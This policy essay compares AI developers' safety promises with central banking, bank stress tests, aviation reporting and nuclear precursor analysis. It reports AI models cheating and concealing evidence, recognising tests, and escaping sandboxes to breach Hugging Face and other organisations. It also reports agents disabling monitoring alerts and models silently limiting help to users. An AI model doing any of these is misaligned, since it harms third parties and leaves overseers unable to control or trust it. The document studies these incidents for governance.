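GPT-5.6 Sol had faults that were easy to see. It cheated and concealed misbehavior, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these faults, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. An AI developer whose test results improved too quickly might therefore lose the trust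 of the people who understand the tests best, whereas a central bank gains trust when its inflation figures improve.

Evaluators can partly get around this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, where it sometimes mentions that the situation looks like a test. OpenAI gave METR access to this reasoning. Goodhart's law applies here too, because a developer that penalized suspicious reasoning during training might only teach the model to leave it out. METR counted OpenAI's avoidance of such training in its favor. It also thought that no test before release could settle whether models were simply evading OpenAI's monitoring, because this would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

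### The part of central banking that has no number

Central banks are also supposed to prevent financial crises, a task that looks much more like AI safety than controlling inflation does. According to the Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record* (2026), the legislation that set up its Financial Policy Committee came into force in April 2013, and the committee's job is to find and reduce threats to the financial system as a whole.

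Governments face the same temptation with bank regulation as with inflation. Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England, said that governments benefit from financial stability but may be tempted to loosen the rules on banks to increase lending and speed up growth. His predecessor, Carney (2020), made a similar point in *The Grand Unifying Theory (and practice) of Macroprudential Policy* and added that elections strengthen the temptation.

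Financial stability has no target to compare with a result. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Strategy* (2023) describes a stable system as one with enough resilience to keep supplying vital services, such as payments and lending, while absorbing shocks instead of amplifying them. It adds that stability does not mean eliminating all risk. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), its Financial Policy Committee judged that risks had increased during the year and that British banks were strong enough to support households and businesses even under stress. Both judgments may well be correct, but the public has no figure to check them against.

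Carney observed that price stability is easy to see, while people usually define financial stability by its absence. A good financial stability policy prevents a crisis, and officials can only estimate how bad that crisis would have been. Bailey also said that success in this field comes when nothing happens. An AI developer that has prevented a disaster can likewise only estimate how bad it would have been.

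Tucker argues that legislators should hand a task to independent officials only if they can set a clear objective that others can monitor. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his list of conditions, which also includes a reasonably settled public view of the goal and a society able to give officials the esteem that keeps them committed to it. Monetary policy meets these conditions fairly well. Tucker thinks managing booms and busts in lending does not, because nobody has proposed an objective for it that can be monitored. He also criticized the supervision of individual banks as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist on keeping each bank's condition secret, so legislators can judge their work only after a bank has failed. The phrase also fits an AI company that keeps its safety tests private.

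Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, explained why the lack of a measure matters to policymakers as well as the public. A central banker who keeps interest rates too low will see wages and prices rise, and can correct the mistake. Someone responsible for financial stability would not yet know which figures signal a mistake. Even the immediate effect of a decision can be unclear. If regulators make banks hold more capital, lenders may relax because the authorities are finally acting, or they may panic because they assume the authorities have seen something alarming in confidential information.

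Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is ambiguous in the same way. Outsiders could not rule out that the company had found a problem it was not disclosing, so they could reasonably have become either more or less confident in Anthropic.

Tucker proposes setting a standard of resilience, which is how severe a shock the financial system should be able to survive, instead of trying to measure stability. This requires a model of how losses spread through the system, an estimate of how often shocks of different sizes occur, and a decision about how much risk of a crisis society will tolerate. Experts can work on the first two, but Tucker argues that elected politicians have to set or approve the tolerance. Money and Banking notes that American law sets no numerical target for the Federal Reserve's version of this goal. It suggests that a target could limit how often a crisis like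 that of 2008 should happen, or use an estimate of how far national output could fall in unusually bad conditions.

AI safety frameworks resemble resilience standards, since they specify dangers and the safeguards that should withstand them. The main difference is that AI companies mostly set their own tolerances. A limit on the frequency of disasters would also take generations to check, because a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the limit was being met.

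Bailey concluded that delegating financial stability to a central bank is a less robust contract than delegating monetary policy, partly because the objective is harder to measure. As a result, lobbying against the rules grows as the last crisis recedes, just when banks should be building up their defenses. Quiet years can weaken a safety promise in the same way, because people who have seen nothing go wrong will start to doubt that the precautions are needed, and the companies paying for them have an incentive to encourage that doubt.

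### Banks that passed their tests

Bank regulators use stress tests, which resemble the tests in an AI safety framework. In a stress test, regulators estimate how much of a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, would remain after a severe economic downturn. The bank passes if enough would be left.

In July 2010 European supervisors tested more than 90 banks, and only seven failed. Prosser writes in *The stress tests that meant nothing* that Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed with ease. A few months later Ireland had to accept a rescue of 85 billion euros from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, much of it intended for those banks. Ireland's central bank had missed the problem even though, according to the German broadcaster DW, it had assumed heavier losses on loans than the European test required.

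The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011) identified two faults. National supervisors defined the pass mark inconsistently, and critics thought it too easy. Banks also had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the much larger amounts elsewhere on their books.

European regulators tried again in 2011 with a stress test of 91 banks. The Franco-Belgian lender Dexia "sailed through", according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), and came close to collapse less than twelve weeks after the results. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that the scenario left out a government default, investors' main worry that summer. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, acknowledged that the test had not reassured markets, especially because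 of how it treated government debt.

Perhaps the regulators were reluctant to publish a scenario in which their own governments went bankrupt. An AI developer may be similarly reluctant to test for some threats, such as its own staff misusing a model. The developer also supplies much of the evidence, as the banks did. The European Banking Authority's *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011) includes a note that each bank supplied its figures through its national supervisor, and that the authority took no responsibility for errors in them.

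The European Commission defended the 2011 tests by saying that the market for government debt had deteriorated since July. That was true, but a stress test is meant to show whether a bank can survive such a deterioration. It is also hard to hold anyone to a test result, because when a bank fails after passing, its supervisors can blame events, and outsiders have to judge for themselves whether the test was lax or the bank was unlucky.

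Bank stress tests can be credible. In 2009 American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banking groups and found that ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The government stood ready to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. Many economists think the tests helped to restore confidence. People had more reason to believe a pass because about half the banks had not received one, and those banks had to add capital.

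### Inflation targets get missed too

A central banker might object that this makes inflation look like a much clearer test of a central bank's promises than it is. British inflation averaged 1.6 percent in the decade after the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997, compared with 9 percent between 1972 and 1992. But it averaged 3.3 percent from 2008 to 2012, well above the target of 2 percent. In its instructions to the Bank, the government accepts that shocks will sometimes cause inflation to miss the target, and since 2013 it has explicitly recognized that bringing inflation back too quickly could harm output and jobs.

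People also argue about whether the target is the right one. A Bank of England (2012) press release on a speech by Mervyn King, then the governor, mentions possibly departing from the inflation target temporarily to reduce the risk of financial crises. Larry Summers, a former American treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that the usual case for central bank independence loses its force when the main problem is too little inflation. Carney said that the focus on price stability had become a "dangerous distraction" before 2008, when inflation was low but the financial system was heading for a collapse that took $15 trillion of public support to stop. In that sense the inflation target was subject to Goodhart's law, because officials hit the number but neglected much of what it was supposed to achieve.

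These are serious criticisms, but they concern what the Bank should aim for and whether to forgive it for missing. Nobody disputes that 3.3% inflation is above the 2% target. In Britain, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister when inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, and can use the letter to argue about causes only because the miss itself is not in doubt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the experts could not say whether the figure was 11 or 270.

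A better reply is that AI safety may not need a single measure, because several partial ones could be enough. Bank regulation offers some support. The main capital rule requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, which encourages them to buy whatever the rule treats as safe. In Europe that has included government bonds. A second rule, the leverage ratio, is based on a bank's total size regardless of risk, so on its own it would encourage banks to hold riskier assets. A bank can exploit either rule fairly easily, but exploiting both at once is harder.

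Several weak tests can together give strong evidence. Suppose a careless developer is twice as likely as a careful one to fail each of five tests. If the tests are independent, the careless developer is 32 times as likely to fail all five. This works only if the developer commits in advance to publishing every result. If it can choose which results to publish, and each measure is as likely to improve as to worsen by chance, it will have at least one improvement to announce 97 percent of the time.

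Someone also has to decide how to combine the measures. One of Tucker's principles is that an agency with several objectives should have them ranked in strict order, so that success on a lesser one cannot make up for failure on a greater one. A rating of AI companies could apply this principle by giving no credit for transparency to a company that had left its model weights easy to steal. Governments and large customers could use such a set of measures, but the general public probably could not, so the measures would not solve Rogoff's coordination problem the way a monthly inflation figure does.

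The five tests may also not be independent. A model that can recognize one can probably recognize the others, so all five scores could improve together even if the model is no safer. Measures from ordinary use would be less vulnerable to this, as road measurements of Volkswagen's emissions were. They would show what models did when they had no particular sign of being tested, including near misses. But the developers hold most of those records.

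## Near-misses that outsiders do not see

Shoppers notice rising prices without reading official statistics, but outsiders rarely notice a near-miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a pilot descends too early and sees the mountain just in time, the passengers land safely and never find out. Likewise, some of the best evidence of how careful an AI developer is may be in events that only its staff know about.

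Most of the 2026 cases involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In several cases, agents broke into real organizations during tests. They did some harm, but much less than they were capable of.

### Who finds out first

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. According to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandbox, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

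An internal OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). The company let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). In early July, agents compromised an internal software service and caused an outage, and they later escaped through another flaw in the same service. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Someone judging the company by its public record on July 15 would not have known any of this.

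Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). In its report, OpenAI describes detecting and investigating the unexpected behavior. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

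If California is right, secrecy is only part of the problem, because a developer that does not watch its tests closely will not notice near-misses either. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Other cases followed the same pattern, in which the public learned of an event weeks or months after it happened.

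| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: uploads to public file-hosting sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | September 16 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organizations breached | Tests from April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies breached | May | About September 19 | Google, after a press report |
| OpenAI: models reach the internet during tests | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
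| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | September | The Australian government, which learned of it on September 10 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: agents turn off monitoring alerts | By October | October 20 | OpenAI |
| Independent researcher: WorkOS | October 25 | By November | WorkOS |

Anthropic itself disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies about four months after it happened (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). In the Medicare case, the Australian government did not learn for twelve weeks that an OpenAI agent had entered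 one of its systems (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

During an experiment, a security researcher's AI agent broke into WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system on October 30, five days after the break-in. By then the agent had finished downloading customer data. The researcher then came forward, and an independent firm confirmed his account. Even a victim that finds the intrusion may not know whose agent was responsible until someone admits it.

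When a near-miss harms no one outside the company, outsiders depend on the developer to disclose it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected when its agents weakened an internal monitoring system. If OpenAI had kept quiet, probably only a leak or an investigation would have revealed the incident.

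IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a broader count by Manifold Security, a company that secures AI systems. Manifold collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 and found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. The true delay is probably longer, because the median leaves out incidents that nobody has revealed.

A 70-day delay would do little harm on its own, just as late news of a breach did little harm in the inflation example. The harm is much greater if a large share of incidents never become public.

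### A record with most of the entries missing

AI disasters are still rare, but lesser failures no longer are. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. KPBS reports that the state's number is also higher than the number outside researchers have found. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI and the state may not mean the same thing by losing control. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

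In principle, eighty incidents are plenty to learn from. Suppose a careful developer has 40 a year and a careless one 80, and the incidents are independent. Someone who saw all of them could tell the two developers apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about three months. Someone who saw only that neither had caused a disaster might need centuries. In practice, one flaw can cause a cluster of incidents, so it would take longer than three months to tell them apart from incidents, but probably not many years.

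Outsiders see only the incidents that someone publishes. If OpenAI had 80 incidents and published 27, outsiders saw about a third of them. That share could easily change from one year to the next, and the public count would then be a poor guide to how many incidents there were.

| | Incidents | Share published | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 80 | 34% | 27 |
| The company halves its incidents and publishes them all | 40 | 100% | 40 |
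| Incidents double and the company publishes fewer | 160 | 15% | 24 |

In this example, the public count of incidents rises by about half for the company that improved and falls slightly for the company that got much worse, so anyone who relied on it would trust the wrong company.

Published accounts also leave out details that outsiders need in order to learn from them. In Manifold's collection, only 24 percent of disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent named the exact model and version. Without the version, outsiders cannot check whether the developer's next model has the same fault.

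Outsiders can sometimes find problems themselves once a model is available. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions that Cohere, another AI company, reported in October that an Alibaba model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Rivals have good reason to look for such problems and publicize them. But they cannot test a model that its developer uses only internally, and an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

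As models improve, developers may miss more incidents, leaving the record less complete. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general, OpenAI's own research found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

### Why a company may keep quiet

According to an old argument in economics, companies can be expected to disclose bad news even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has information, and the seller can stay silent but cannot lie, buyers will assume the worst when the seller says nothing. The seller with the best news therefore reveals it. The remaining sellers then look worse on average, so the best of them discloses too, and this continues until only the seller with the worst news has nothing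 to gain by disclosing.

If buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, the seller has a reason to disclose what it knows, but Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this fails when buyers are unsure whether the seller has any information. A silent AI developer might be hiding an incident or might not have had one. If half of all developers have a serious near-miss in a given year and none of them reports it, the chance that a silent developer had one is 50 percent, so its silence doesn't make it look worse. If 95 percent have one, people should assume that a silent developer did too. OpenAI replied to the California lawsuit that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If the public came to believe this, a company could no longer protect itself by saying nothing, though it could still hide how many incidents it had and how bad they were.

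Hauser (2016), in *Promoting a Reputation for Quality*, examines what hiding does to a firm's reasons to be careful. He starts with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's firm, whose buyers learn that a product is bad only when it fails, and lets the firm pay to suppress bad news such as a failed safety test. Let c be the yearly cost of taking full care and h the yearly cost of hiding all the bad news about a bad product. If r is the interest rate and λ is how often one product replaces another, the firm never takes care when:

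h < (1 + r/λ)c

Suppose that full care costs 10 percent of revenue, the interest rate is 10 percent and the firm replaces its product about once a year. The firm then takes no care if it can hide all bad news for less than 11 percent of revenue. This is because it never loses more than the cost of hiding the news, however bad the product is, and it pays that cost only until it replaces the product.

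Buyers in the model can work this out, so they know that a quiet year proves nothing. They also expect each new product to be bad, so their confidence in a firm that starts at 90 percent falls to 33 percent after a year of successful hiding. The firm would be better off if it could commit to never hiding anything. Hauser shows that a very patient firm would generally pay more for that commitment than it spends on hiding, and suggests this as a reason firms hire outside monitors.

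Unlike Hauser's firm, an AI developer can sometimes hide a near-miss with almost no effort, because no journalist has heard of it. The easiest way may be to keep poor logs, so that the company has no record to conceal. The public may not reason as well as Hauser's buyers, and may take silence as good news.

A company that hides an incident also risks getting caught. Suppose an incident costs the company A in lost trust if it admits it and C if someone else exposes it, and the chance of exposure is p. The company does better to admit it only if:

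A < p × C

Suppose a company can hide a near-miss, with a one-in-five chance of an exposure that would cost it $500 million. It will come forward only if doing so costs it less than $100 million. A harsher penalty for coming forward would make companies stop reporting without making them more careful, because they could hide the incident and lose $100 million on average. If people punish confessions as severely as cover-ups, a company will never confess to anything that might stay secret.

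But if a company is completely forgiven for any incident it admits, fear for its reputation no longer gives it a reason to prevent the next one. People who want companies both to admit incidents and to prevent them have to make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a promise that resembles the commitment in Hauser's model. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company would disclose cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. Any employee can flag a case and, if colleagues overrule their concerns, take it to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, take longer.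 Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

Outsiders can see that OpenAI publishes reports, but they can't check that it publishes all the ones it should unless someone independent has access to the company's internal records.

Two months later California sued, relying partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A rival's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had published nothing and told the state as little as possible. They could also conclude the opposite, because much of the state's complaint is about concealment, including the gap between 80 incidents and 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to YAC News, OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. OpenAI replied that it had been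 open with the attorney general's office. Other companies will probably learn more from how the court treats incidents that OpenAI had already published than from anything either side said in November.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a way for people to report mistakes with little penalty. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

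The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names, sends the reporter a receipt, issues warnings about urgent hazards and puts the accounts in a public database.

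In return, the reporter gets limited immunity. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license if they filed a report within ten days. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Someone who makes an honest mistake therefore usually has little to lose by admitting it.

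Pilots have a reason to be careful even with this protection, since they are on the plane. AI developers bear much less of the risk they create, so forgiving their mistakes would leave them with a weaker incentive than pilots have to avoid the next one.

The anonymity also makes the system much less useful for establishing an airline's reputation. An outsider can learn from the database that crews misread a certain kind of instruction, but not whether one airline's crews do it more than another's. NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The system is for learning how to fly more safely, and people file reports partly because passengers cannot use them to choose an airline.

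An AI version would struggle even to keep reports anonymous. Thousands of pilots could have misread a clearance on a given day, but only a few companies could have lost control of a frontier model. An account with enough technical detail to help other developers would often identify the company. Protecting individual employees might work better, since a company has many of them. KPBS reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety.

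### Turning near-misses into probabilities

American nuclear regulators take a different approach, in which plants have to report certain events and the public can see which plant had them.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that the same event at full power could have damaged the core. His warning did not reach the operators of the company's other reactors. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at one of those reactors, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

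The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor program that year. Its analysts take a real event at a plant and estimate how likely it was to damage the reactor's core. They start with a model of the ways an accident could unfold and how often each safety system fails. They then mark whatever failed in the real event as failed and calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too.

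Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a last line of defense that fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 50,000. If one generator is out for repairs during the storm, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Even if the core is undamaged in both cases, the second is fifty times as dangerous.

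The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program treats an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission's analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

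Regulators can also combine these estimates. If an industry has ten precursors a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, it should expect about one such accident every thousand years at that rate. Regulators can see this figure rise or fall long before an accident happens. A similar figure would help greatly with AI, where the alternative is to wait for disasters.

OpenAI's incidents in May and July look like good candidates for this kind of analysis because both involved the same service and the later failure was much worse. According to the company's technical report, the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the breach as unsafe, so analysts could estimate how much risk OpenAI added by testing without them.

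But they would soon run out of data. They could not estimate, for example, how likely the agents were, once they had reached the internet, to break into a hospital or a power company instead of a host for AI models. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, and a reactor can be damaged in a limited number of ways. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents, which can find routes that their developers did not think of. The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that gets past one safeguard may use what it learned to get past another.

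Even the nuclear program depends on someone finding a problem. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse had been growing for years before anyone looked closely enough to see it.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report some incidents. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the other two already apply.

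| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and how soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly summary from 2027, without company names |
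| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar events | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's annual report |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or severe disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No general right to see the reports |

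These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, so they leave out most near-misses by design. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach did neither, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains that the attorney general sued under older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

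SB 53 does cover some near-misses. A developer has to report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that turned off OpenAI's monitoring alerts might qualify, since they were doing ordinary coding work at the time. But the developer first judges whether the agents were deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe had increased, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn of the incident.

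European rules are broader in some respects. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the AI Act have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack by a model. However, the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. Constantin points out that it may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed for most of the breach. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a public product, so the Act could cover it but not the unreleased one.

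Deadlines that run from the moment of discovery also favor companies that discover less, because those companies have less to report.

Confidential reports can still help governments, which could notice that several companies have had the same problem and warn the rest. But they have much less effect on companies' reputations. OpenAI's voluntary scheme may leave incidents out, but its reports carry the company's name. California's yearly summary will combine the incidents of all developers and remove the names, so customers will not be able to tell which developers had them.

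## Who punishes a broken safety promise

When wage-setters stop believing a central bank's inflation promise, they demand higher wages to protect themselves, and this hurts the bank. Few of the people who watch an AI developer can protect themselves in a way that also hurts the company. A subscriber who cancels because the company dropped a safety promise loses a useful tool, is no safer from an engineered pandemic, and barely affects the company. Anyone who wants to punish the company has to persuade many others to join in, even though each of them would lose something by doing so.

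Whether people punish a broken promise matters as much as whether they notice it. If everyone notices but only one person in ten acts on it, the company loses about a tenth of what it would lose if everyone acted. Enforcement is then as weak as if people noticed only one breach in ten. In the inflation example, that detection rate raised the lowest believable promise from 0.3 to 5 percent.

| Audience | What it can withhold | How a broken safety promise affects it |
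|---|---|---|
| Customers | Revenue | They usually get a better model sooner |
| Investors | Capital | They may earn more, unless fines or lawsuits follow |
| Staff | Their work and their silence | Some feel betrayed, but many own shares in the company |
| Insurers | Cheap cover, or any cover | They pay for harm, but only harm they have insured |
| Rivals | Their own restraint | They have less reason to stay cautious |
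| Governments | Permission to sell, contracts, freedom from lawsuits | They take the blame for disasters, but want their own companies to lead |

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly went back on a promise to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and version 3.0 of the policy removed it. Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself "to the mast". Kovner used the same image for independent central banks.

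Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the policy's thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade rivals and governments to act, but its uncertainty made its case weak.

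Anthropic also said that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest grade of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

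Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, give a further reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They write that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would bring costly safeguards or even a pause. A central bank would have the same problem if it compiled the inflation figures itself and its leaders had to resign when the figures rose too high.

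The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place, but moved the more demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

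Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes someone complaining that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others remembered hearing in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, an assurance the company had also dropped.

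Habryka was among the critics, but he thought the old policy unworkable and supported abandoning it. He still thought a company should answer for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right. thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. He now has more hope of a company taking a particular stand today than of it keeping a promise to take one later. Kydland and Prescott made a similar point about governments. thezvi also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. It is debatable whether the six-week delay in November qualifies.

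Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but came to accept it. They reasoned that keeping the pledge would have meant either falling behind or using the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new risk was small. Dropping it openly seemed better than either. They still expect the change to make the release of dangerously risky models more likely, because breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A report that admits the risk is too high and justifies the release anyway would not provoke the same reaction.

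### What happened to the company afterwards

Anthropic's business grew quickly over the following months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to its investor page. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 nine months later. In November Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day of trading (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)).

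This growth does not show that dropping the pledge cost Anthropic nothing, and certainly not that it helped. Distrust could have cut third-quarter revenue by a tenth, from $18.9 billion to $17.0 billion, without anyone outside the company being able to tell. Many people also thought the change was justified, so their reaction is an imperfect test of how they would treat a company that simply cheated. But wages and interest rates would respond if a central bank abandoned its inflation target, and no comparable sign of lost trust appeared after Anthropic dropped its pledge.

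Customers can change a company's behavior when a decision hurts them directly. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its documentation that its Fable and Mythos models would recognize requests aimed at building frontier language models and limit their own usefulness without telling the user. AI researchers were furious. Within days Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible, and Willison (2026) quotes its apology to *Wired* for making "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that the company kept the restriction, partly because it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up.

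Each researcher had a reason to complain or use another model, so they did not need to organize a boycott. But they were objecting to a safeguard, or at least to the way Anthropic had hidden it. When a company releases a model too early, its customers get something useful sooner and most of the risk falls on other people, so the customers have little reason of their own to punish the company.

Investors in Anthropic have less formal power than investors in most companies. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the seven founders kept just over half of the votes. Outside shareholders can still sell, but pausing means giving up revenue, so withdrawing a pledge to pause probably makes the shares more attractive. The prospectus warned that the company's public positions on safety and regulation could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

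In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recalls that staff protests led Google to announce in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. When Google later signed a contract with Israel that seemed to move it back towards national security work, some employees protested and Google dismissed them. In 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and geopolitics. Engineers are hard to replace, but they often hold shares, and those who feel most strongly may leave and lose their influence inside the company.

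Anthropic's employees can object without leaving the company. The policy's version history describes a channel for reporting possible violations, with protection against retaliation (Anthropic, 2026). This could help enforce the promises that remain, but it does not cover promises the company has withdrawn.

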